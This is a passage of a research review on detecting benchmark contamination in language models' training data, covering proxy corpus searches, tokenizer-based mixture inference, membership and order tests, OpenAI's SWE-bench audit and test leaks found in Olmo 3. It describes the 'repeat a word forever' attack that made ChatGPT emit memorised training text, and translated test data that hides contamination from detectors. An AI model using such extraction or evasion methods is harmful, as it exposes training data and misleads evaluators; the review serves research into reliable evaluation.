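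The matching rule can affect the result as much as the corpus does. Infini-gram mini's bulletin gives HellaSwag a dirty rate of 0.0% in seven of its eight corpora and 0.1% in the other, although Meta found 8.4% in Llama 2's data. Meta tested the complete item, including the answer, and allowed up to four differing tokens in a match. For the bulletin, Xu and colleagues searched for exact strings from the question or its context. With such differences in method, an auditor who had a perfect copy of a developer's corpus could still report a different rate from the developer's.

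An auditor could not easily repeat the audit by Li and colleagues today. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the Bing search API that August, so the first step probably needs a different search engine, which would return different pages. The step that checks addresses against Common Crawl's index doesn't depend on Bing. The original audit cost about $900, at roughly $15 per 1,000 queries. It could not cover reading tests because Bing limited query length. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that their method might not detect contamination from non-public databases or data a developer had paid people to write.

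### Text recovered from ChatGPT

Some evidence of how closely public corpora match a closed one comes from training text that a closed model has reproduced. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that when told to repeat a single word forever, ChatGPT sometimes switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. To identify the copied passages, they built a stand-in for OpenAI's corpus from four public collections, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, which came to 9 TB after they removed duplicate documents.

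The researchers counted a passage of model output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in the public collections. They chose that length by comparing news articles with older web text, finding no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubling that number to be safe. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Matches this long are very unlikely to be coincidences, so OpenAI's closed corpus must share a good deal of text with the public collections. This is much firmer evidence of overlap than the fact that both draw on the web.

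The overlap was far from complete. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 on the web but only 70 in their 9 TB collection, about 47% of the passages they could trace. Part of the shortfall arose because the manual search accepted near-copies and the collection search did not. The other 344 outputs may have been invented, or copied from text that is not on the public web, and an outsider can't tell which.

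For benchmark items, the proxy's recall could well be lower than 47%. Models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, and those passages are also the most likely to appear in any large public collection. A public corpus is much more likely to miss a test question that the developer collected only once. Even a single copy can be enough to affect a score, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* by Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), who searched the real training data of seven models and found that ignoring rare matches hid contamination.

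Adding more text of the same kind helps less and less. Nasr and colleagues would have found slightly under 20% as much memorised text with a random 200 GB sample of their collection as they did with all 9 TB. They estimated that doubling the collection might add another 20%. But searching the whole web more than doubled the number of matches among the 494 outputs, perhaps because it added different kinds of pages.

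Size alone does not explain how much each of the four collections contributed. RefinedWeb, at about 1 TB, contributed the fewest matches, even though the Pile is much smaller. Almost every match found in the 2 TB of RedPajama was also in another collection. Nasr and colleagues infer that the model's training data resembled Dolma or the Pile more than RefinedWeb. An auditor who can add only one more corpus should therefore choose one with different sources, even if it is smaller.

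These results concern pretraining data. Two OpenAI models that had probably gone through different post-training had memorised the same passages, which suggests that the text came from pretraining, the stage they shared. The test did not measure how well public text stands in for post-training data.

### Clues from tokenizers

An auditor who knew what kinds of text a developer used could choose better proxies. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) describes a way to estimate this from a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Some developers publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can calculate the cost of a query.

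Most tokenizers start with single bytes, which are roughly characters, and learn longer pieces from a sample of text. At each step, the program merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into one. A published tokenizer lists its merges in order, so anyone can see which pair was most frequent at each step.

Suppose the sample contained only English and computer code. In a million characters of English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 20,000 times and a semicolon followed by a new line never occurs. In a million characters of code, the counts are 4,000 and 12,000. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the whole sample. With a as the share of code:

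12,000a ≥ 20,000(1 − a) + 4,000a

This gives a ≥ 0.71, so at least 71% of the sample was code. Each later merge adds more inequalities, some of which set an upper limit. Hayase and colleagues used thousands of merges and solved for the mixture that violated the inequalities least.

The method worked well on tokenizers whose training data was known. Its typical error was about 1.3 percentage points with five kinds of text, such as books, web pages and code, and about 0.02 points with five languages. It did much worse when the samples used for counting came from a different source than the tokenizer's training data. For ten languages, using Wikipedia instead of ordinary web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

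The training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which OpenAI reused for GPT-4, is estimated to be 63% code, 27% web pages and 7% books. The estimate for the tokenizer of Anthropic's first Claude models is 58% code and 17% books. If the models' own training corpora had similar mixtures, a search of ordinary web pages would miss much of both developers' data.

A developer can train its tokenizer on different text from its model, and Meta seems to have done so. According to Meta, web pages supplied about 82% of the data for the first Llama model and books 4.5%. Hayase and colleagues estimated from the model's tokenizer that the tokenizer's own training text was 11% web pages and 23% books. For Llama 3, Meta took 100,000 merges from OpenAI's tokenizer and added its own, so most of Llama 3's tokenizer reflects OpenAI's data. Anthropic has not published the tokenizer for Claude 3. Estimates based on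 tokenizers give an auditor a reason to add code and books to a proxy, but they are too unreliable to set the proportions, and they can't show whether a particular test item was in the corpus.

### What the errors do to a score

The two errors affect an audit differently. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 150 of them are in the closed corpus. The model correctly answers 90% of those 150 items and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 64.5%, so contamination has raised it by 4.5 points.

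A broad proxy flags 277 items, 120 of which are in the closed corpus. Its precision is 120/277, or 43%, and its recall is 120/150, or 80%. The model scores 73.0% on the flagged items, 157 of which it has not seen, and 61.2% on the other 723, 30 of which it has seen. The auditor therefore measures a gap of about 12 points, while the true difference between seen and unseen items is 30 points.

The relationship is simple:

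measured gap = true gap × (precision − share of unflagged items that the model has seen)

Here that is 30 × (0.433 − 0.041), or 11.8 points. The table compares the broad proxy with a narrow one that flags only 40 items:

| | Broad proxy | Narrow proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 277 | 40 |
| Flagged items in the closed corpus | 120 | 30 |
| Precision | 43% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Score on flagged items | 73.0% | 82.5% |
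| Score on the other items | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Measured gap | 11.8 points | 18.8 points |

The narrow proxy better estimates how much seeing an item helps the model. The broad proxy better estimates how the model would have scored without contamination, since 61.2% is much closer to the true 60%. An auditor should therefore search widely and accept false alarms to get a trustworthy score, but use a proxy with few false alarms to show that contamination helped.

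These calculations assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to how hard an item is. That may well be false, because people probably copy well-known, easier questions more often. If the model got 70% of the false alarms right instead of 60%, the measured gap would rise from 12 points to 17. A model that had seen none of the items could show a gap of 10 points because the flagged items were easier. The auditor would have trouble distinguishing that result from the 12 points produced by real contamination.

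### Testing a proxy on an open model

A researcher can measure a proxy's errors by treating an open-data model as if it were closed. The researcher searches both the model's published training data and the proxy for every benchmark item, using the same matching rule. The matches in the published data serve as the reference list, and comparing the proxy's matches with it gives the proxy's precision and recall for each benchmark. The researcher can also use each list to calculate the gap between the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. Comparing the two gaps would show whether easy questions distort the result.

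The rates that Xu and colleagues published already allow a rough version of this test. Pythia, a family of open models, was trained on the Pile. Suppose an auditor did not know that and searched DCLM-baseline instead. MMLU is 13.2% dirty in the Pile and 27.7% dirty in DCLM-baseline. Even if all the items that are dirty in the Pile were also dirty in DCLM-baseline, only 48% of the flagged items (13.2/27.7) would be in Pythia's training data. The corresponding maximum is 69% for OpenbookQA, 7% for SQuAD and 4% for ARC-Challenge.

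The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on recall. If a developer had trained on DCLM-baseline and an auditor searched only the January 2025 crawl, the audit could find at most 49% of the dirty MMLU items and 7% of the dirty SQuAD items. A careful auditor would have a better proxy than this, with closer dates and several corpora combined. But these limits are the best case for this pairing, since they assume that the smaller set of dirty items lies entirely inside the larger one.

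Singh and colleagues had access to the Pile and to Meta's closed training data for the first Llama models, and they searched both for the items of 13 benchmarks. They wanted to compare matching rules, so they checked each model against its own training data and did not test how well a public corpus predicts which items are in Llama's data. Someone with the same access could run that test. RedPajama would be a natural proxy, because its makers built it to reproduce Llama's data from Meta's description.

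A good result on an open model would still overstate how well the proxy matches a closed corpus. Open-data models draw mostly on public web text, often from the same collections that auditors search. OLMo 2, for example, took most of its pretraining data from DCLM-baseline, so a search of DCLM-baseline would show nearly perfect recall. The researcher should exclude any collection that the model and the proxy share, and treat recall on the remaining data as an upper limit for a commercial model that also trained on licensed archives, user conversations and synthetic text.

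## Can the model's own behaviour replace access to its data?

A proxy search gives an auditor a list of suspect test items but doesn't show which of them were in the closed corpus. The auditor can usually query the model trained on that corpus, and test whether it responds to the suspect items differently than to text it has never seen. Such tests can sometimes confirm contamination, but they are much worse at ruling it out.

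### Testing the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on the order of questions in a benchmark file. When that order is arbitrary, as it often is, a model that has never seen the file should give the published order about the same probability as any other. A model that trained on the file may have memorised the order and so give it a higher probability.

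The auditor joins the questions into one long text and calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole of it. The auditor then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, say 99 times. If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The p-value is the chance of the published order ranking at least this high by luck:

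p = (shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) ÷ (shuffles + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p = (0 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.01 if the published order ranks first, and p = 0.05 if four shuffles rank above it.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. That is too high for an auditor who checks hundreds of benchmarks, since a few clean ones would reach 0.01 by luck. Oren and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the test that cuts the file into pieces, usually 50. It compares the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffles, then tests whether the published order does better across all the pieces.

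To try out the test, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten test sets added. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, in one case with a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further trial, the detection limit was around four copies. This is a serious weakness if the developer removes duplicate documents, because only one copy may remain. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy hardly affected scores, but Singh and colleagues found that ignoring rare matches hid contamination.

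The test requires token probabilities, which many commercial APIs do not supply. It also requires a benchmark whose published order is random. If the questions are sorted by topic, a model may give that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues checked MMLU for this problem with BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. They dropped 14 of the benchmark's 57 files because the test flagged at least one of these models.

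Finally, the test works only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. It therefore suits GSM8K better than MMLU. Most of GSM8K may have reached one crawl from a single site, but MMLU's questions seem to be scattered over many sites, so a model trained on those pages would not have encountered them in order.

Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination when they tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier part of the ARC science test. They treat this result as borderline because they ran 31 tests, and the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 3% even if every model were clean. Llama 2 7B had a p-value of 0.014 on the remaining MMLU files, which fits Meta's own search, where it found some of MMLU in Llama 2's training data. The order test gives neither a contamination rate nor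 a list of contaminated items, so an auditor could not use it to correct the score.

### Guessing from probabilities

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text raises the probability that the model gives it, so a high probability is a sign of exposure, but a weak one, because a model also gives a high probability to any simple or conventional sentence. Some methods correct for this by looking only at the least likely words in the text. Others compare the text's probability with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

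Results on large models have still been weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two explanations. Developers train on huge datasets and often show the model each document only once, so a single document may leave little trace. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

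Some methods have appeared to work because researchers compared seen and unseen texts of different kinds. Suppose the seen texts are web pages from 2022 and the unseen ones are news articles from 2025. A rule that labels any text mentioning 2025 as unseen would do well without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that such simple rules could reliably separate the seen and unseen samples used in existing evaluations. An auditor who compares test items flagged using a proxy corpus with unflagged ones risks the same mistake, because widely copied questions may be older or more conventional than the rest.

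Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the method works on large models if the tester pools evidence from many documents. A benchmark has hundreds of items to pool, but the pooled result applies only to the set as a whole, so it can't show which of the flagged items are false alarms.

### How often the pooled tests are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three pooled methods on 25 models, including ones specialised in medicine and Polish. In each case they knew whether the model had trained on the dataset in question. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

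LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with a similar one that the model was not trained on. It combines several membership scores and tests whether they give stronger evidence of training on the suspect set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no such comparison set. It compares the suspect texts with imitations written by another language model.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) puts one item from the dataset in front of another as an example. If the dataset is new to the model, the example usually helps it predict the second item. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items that the model predicts less well with the example. A score above 80% counts as contaminated, one below 60% as clean, and anything in between as inconclusive.

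Adding up the study's results by method gives:

| Method | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

Even 73% is only about seven percentage points better than always answering "not trained". That answer would have been right about 220 times out of 335, because in about two-thirds of the cases the model had not trained on the data. LLM Dataset Inference detected 23 of the 48 datasets that a model had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that it had not.

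Some of those false alarms came from OLMo 2, which had trained on the training portion of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged all three. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test portion as the unseen set, and suspect that the two portions of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style. A random, unpublished part of the benchmark would be a safer comparison set, but auditors can't create one after the whole benchmark has been released.

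Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks are too small to train a good imitator. A classifier could tell the real texts from the imitations without using the audited model. When the imitator was trained on far more text, the method's correct answers on one group of models rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32.

CoDeC's poor result contrasts with the almost perfect separation of seen from unseen datasets reported in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method. Zawalski and colleagues compared training data with material published after the model's cutoff, while Zarzecki and colleagues often compared two portions of the same dataset. Zawalski and colleagues also found that training a model on some MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score for MMLU questions it had not seen, and they say that a high score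 does not prove a dataset was in the corpus. CoDeC therefore could not show whether a developer had trained only on a benchmark's training portion or on its test questions too.

### An audit without token probabilities

Many developers of closed models let outsiders see only the text that a model produces. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoDeC's idea to these models. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, then asks again with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts make some wrong predictions right and some right predictions wrong. The contamination score is the share of these changes that are from right to wrong.

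In one example, using a patent text from Pythia's training data, the extracts spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, for a score of 85% (11/13). With a patent text from 2025, they spoiled 1 and corrected 10, for a score of 9%.

Only about one token in ten changes, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues test 16 tokens per document, chosen from the wording that the document shares with the extracts. Testing 100 documents with and without the extracts therefore takes 3,200 queries.

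They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a dataset the model was trained on scores higher than one it was not. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 11 open models, their method averaged 0.952, while three earlier methods that also lacked token probabilities scored between 0.56 and 0.73. Accuracy on single documents was only about 0.74, so this method can't reliably sort a proxy's flagged items either. Post-training hardly affected the results, except for OLMo 7B, whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

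The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so differences in date may have helped. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such differences would not easily explain why relevant extracts make predictions worse.

The method did not work well on the five commercial models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, so they produced the right token only about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored close to material from 2026. The researchers suggest that very capable models already predict familiar text so well that the extracts change few answers.

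None of the five models scored higher on MMLU than on the 2026 material. The test also failed to pick out other text that the models had probably seen, so this result is not evidence against the proxy searches that found MMLU questions across the web.

### Asking a model to recite the answer

A model that reproduces a long, distinctive answer provides much more direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI relied on such evidence when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI questioned models but does not describe any search of training data, even for OpenAI's own model.

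The audit began when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some of the tests required details missing from the task description. In one task from Django, a web-development toolkit, a solution had to use a setting called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting might have been added around version 4.1, which was correct. A flawed task like this can expose contamination because a model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name.

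OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and 15 turns to elicit it. A second model rated the replies, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

All three models recalled an official fix or exact details of a task description in at least some cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing the task's ID and part of its description. Gemini gave a corrected rule for checking usernames after seeing only the ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the code below it. The official fix deleted those lines, so they were in the project before the fix. The answer therefore shows that Claude had trained on the project's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had trained on the fix.

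These examples confirm that each model had seen relevant material, though the source may have been the original software projects rather than the benchmark. They don't show how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It reported that models did better on problems they had seen, but gave no figures for the difference.

The audit also shows how limited a developer's evidence can be. OpenAI could search its own corpus, but it had to assess Anthropic's and Google's models by questioning them, as an outsider would. Its main advantage over an outsider was that it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning. Even a complete search of OpenAI's data would not have shown whether GPT-5.2 remembered a fix well enough to use it.

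OpenAI used the same questioning on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said a couple of models seemed slightly familiar with one or two of the source projects. The makers of AgentSeal had found text from the official fix in another repository for 32% of the public tasks. Both findings could be right, since a model may have learned from a fix without being able to recite it.

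### Fresh and rewritten questions

Auditors can also test whether a score is inflated without knowing what was in the corpus. They give the model new questions of the same kind, or reworded versions of the old ones, and compare the scores. If the model does much worse on questions it cannot have seen, it may have memorised the originals.

Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 old questions and 74% on 500 new ones. The 6-point drop has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the new questions might be harder. The auditor can check this with an older model that predates both sets. If the older model's score falls by 4 points, only 2 points of the newer model's drop are left to explain, which is well within the margin of error.

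A simple comparison of scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro could be misleading, because a model could score lower on Pro even if it had memorised nothing from Verified. Watkins said that software engineers would need less than an hour for about 90% of the Verified tasks, while many Pro tasks take longer. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken.

Closer matching helps, but the result can still be unclear. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tested how well models found the file that needed changing in benchmark tasks and in matched controls. By every estimate, models did better on the benchmark tasks, as would be expected with contamination, but on the main measure none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The study also warns that such a gap would not show that contamination was the cause.

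Rewriting existing questions keeps the subject the same, but it can make a question ambiguous or its arithmetic harder. It can also fail to expose memorisation if the model remembers the method as well as the wording. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview did slightly better on altered chart questions is therefore good evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling answers, but it doesn't rule out that seeing the originals helped in other ways.

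### When a test finds nothing

A model can benefit from test questions without showing the usual signs of contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions. All four then did better on the English originals, with Mistral 7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0%, but a membership test on the English questions did no better than guessing. This training came in a concentrated final round, so a few translated pages in a huge corpus might have much less effect. Later training can also hide signs of contamination by changing how a model responds to a prompt.

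A test can also miss contamination because the benchmark is too small or the signal too faint. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of seen items that a test will probably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The constant corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 1,000 items and an e of 0.3, the smallest detectable share is 26%.

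In the earlier example of a proxy's errors, 150 of 1,000 items were in the closed corpus. This test would detect that contamination only about 41% of the time. Testing only the 277 items that the broad proxy flagged, 43% of which the model had seen, would raise the chance of detection to about 70%, provided the auditor had enough unseen items of the same kind for comparison. A proxy can therefore make a behavioural test more sensitive, even though the test can't show which of the proxy's matches are correct.

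These percentages are rough. In trials by Shihab and colleagues, the formula's recommended sample sizes were too unreliable in all nine cases that passed their checks, so they had to simulate the whole test instead. With either method, the auditor needs examples that the model is known to have seen, and similar unseen ones, to measure how well the test separates them. Without examples from the closed corpus, an outsider has to guess e, and so cannot say how much contamination a negative result rules out.

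## What does full access reveal in models that publish their data?

Auditors use behavioural tests and proxy searches to guess what a closed corpus contains, but they can inspect a published corpus directly. Researchers have looked most closely at AI2's Olmo 3 family, and they found test material that AI2 had missed.

### How AI2 cleaned the data

AI2 wrote a tool called decon to remove benchmark items from Olmo 3's training data. It looked for matches with every benchmark in AI2's evaluation suite. It also checked the benchmarks' training portions, because AI2 sometimes tested the model on them to get a larger sample.

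To save time, decon checks n-grams only at regular intervals. If it checks every tenth 5-gram, a copied fifty-token question contains four or five of the 5-grams it checks, and changing one token alters at most one of them. When decon finds a match, it examines the surrounding text more closely.

AI2 concentrated on cleaning the data for midtraining and for a later stage that uses the same data to teach the model to handle long documents. It cited research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, though that reasoning would also apply to post-training, which comes later still. Midtraining data is also much easier to clean than pretraining data, since Olmo 3's midtraining mix has about 100 billion tokens and its pretraining mix has about 6 trillion.

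AI2 updated the family to Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five smaller models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 snapshots saved during training. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-GPU machine, so a researcher could train it twice, with and without a test set in the training data, as Jiang and colleagues did with an earlier small model. AI2 intends Olmicro as a modern successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores close to chance on MMLU and is therefore of little use for studying the effect of having seen MMLU questions. However, Olmicro has no post-training data, so Olmo 3 remains the better subject for an audit of every training stage.

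### Test puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data

The most serious leak in Olmo 3 was in its post-training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report that the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the instruction-following version, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. At least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger were in the data with their solutions. AI2 had published a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error.

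The leak's effect on the score was probably small. AI2 reported that Olmo 3 solved 18% of the puzzles after training on instruction examples, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the answer pairs, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning. They attribute the last 4.5 points to training on the test. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning on other problems could also have helped.

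Olmo 3 trained on about half of the test and still failed two-thirds of it. In reinforcement learning, developers normally use the solution to grade the model's attempts without showing it to the model, so a puzzle the model never solves may teach it little. An auditor who assumed the model had mastered every leaked puzzle would greatly overestimate how much the leak raised its score.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), which traces the models and datasets that developers use to build new models, reports that AI2 had checked a different branch of the family, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, for ZebraLogic contamination. AI2 trained the model with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is right. If a model's score rises anyway, the answers may already have been in its training data. A simple text search of the Instruct data would have found the copied puzzles.

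Training settings can reveal problems that an auditor would miss by searching the training data alone. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* reports that Nvidia listed part of the programming test LiveCodeBench as a validation set for one of its Nemotron models. Developers use a validation set to monitor training and choose between versions of a model. Nvidia also reported LiveCodeBench results as evidence of the models' ability. If the validation set shares questions with the test used for those results, choosing the version with the best validation score raises the reported score, even if the model never trained on any test questions.

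### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for semantic duplicates. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The training item may pose the same task, pose a broader task that includes the test task, or supply the key idea for solving it.

They embedded a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, along with all of its post-training data. The text totaled about 260 GB, and embedding it took two days on eight GPUs. Embedding all the pretraining data would take roughly 200 days on the same machine, or 38,000 GPU-hours. A large developer could easily afford that, but few outsiders could.

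The researchers then looked for the nearest training items to each item in four benchmarks. They found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries, and few duplicates of ZebraLogic's puzzles beyond the exact copies. The other two benchmarks were MBPP, which tests short Python tasks for beginners, and a set of 468 Codeforces problems. For each item in these two, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each match was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

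All of the MBPP tasks and 76% of the Codeforces problems had at least one match that counted as a duplicate. One MBPP task, for example, is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains a function that does the same job with different code.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs. It did worse when one task was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

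The researchers describe their totals as lower bounds because the judge missed real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data. This seems too confident for Codeforces, where they counted a problem as contaminated if any one of up to 500 matches was judged a duplicate. If the two models together wrongly accepted only 0.3% of pairs, and the errors were independent, about 78% of problems with no duplicates would still appear contaminated after 500 checks each. Real errors probably cluster on certain problems, which would make the effect smaller, but the 76% figure could still be far off. The more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of Codeforces problems whose closest match was judged a duplicate, because it depends on far fewer judgments.

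False alarms cannot explain the MBPP result, since the judge accepted 40% of a random sample of close matches. But the result may reflect how common MBPP's tasks are more than anything particular to Olmo 3. Programmers often need to flatten lists, for example, so any large collection of code will contain functions that do it, whether or not anyone copied the test.

### What the standard filters miss

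Spiesberger and colleagues also ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share that each one removed:

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

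The comparison slightly understates how well these filters work, because AI2 had already removed many of the copies that are easiest to find from the midtraining data. Still, one would expect this result from filters that compare strings.

A developer can also search its own data by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia checked post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Nvidia reduced each training sample to its problem statement, used two similarity measures to find possible matches, and had a language model judge each pair. It then removed the 20,671 samples that the model judged severely contaminated, about 0.09% of the data. Of these samples, 5,878 were for reinforcement learning. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

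Nvidia's 6.0% is far below the rates for Olmo 3, but it does not show that Nvidia started with cleaner data, because the benchmarks were different and Nvidia removed only severe cases. Spiesberger and colleagues also counted broader tasks and key ideas. An auditor who searches by meaning has to decide how similar a match must be to count as contamination.

### Training on duplicates

Finding a semantic duplicate doesn't show that it raised the model's score. To test whether duplicates have this effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct further on half of the items in a benchmark, using either exact copies or reworded versions, and then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for the training items. They also tested the model on a related benchmark as a control, to see whether it had improved at similar problems in general.

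The table gives accuracy in percent. Ranges cover several ways of rewording the items.

| Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Reworded versions | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
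| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded versions | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so memorized answers cannot explain the gain. The benchmark's mysteries were generated from similar logical structures, and the model seems to have learned how to solve that kind of mystery. Some of the gain may also come from imitating Claude's reasoning, since a better source of worked solutions led to larger gains.

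The usual comparison of clean and dirty items can miss most of the effect of contamination. In the exact-copy experiment, training on some of the MuSR items raised the whole score by more than 20 points. But an auditor who knew exactly which items those were would find 87.9% accuracy on them and 87.3% on the clean ones, and might conclude that contamination had added almost nothing. If training on some items also helps with the rest, an auditor cannot correct the score even with a perfect list of contaminated items.

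The other benchmarks gave different results. Exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mainly with those tasks, while reworded versions helped with both halves of the benchmark. Rewording ZebraLogic puzzles gave little or no benefit, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test.

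Training on similar items that were not duplicates changed the MuSR and MBPP scores by less than 3 points and reduced the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Practice on the same subject was therefore not enough to produce the gains seen with duplicates.

### A realistic amount of contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce a natural level of contamination, since commercial models aren't trained solely on half a benchmark. For MBPP, 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to a task were duplicates, so they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP task (0.4 × 0.001).

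They took 10,000 instruction examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. They then trained three models on this mix and compared them with versions trained on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the gains in percentage points were:

| Model | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
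| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

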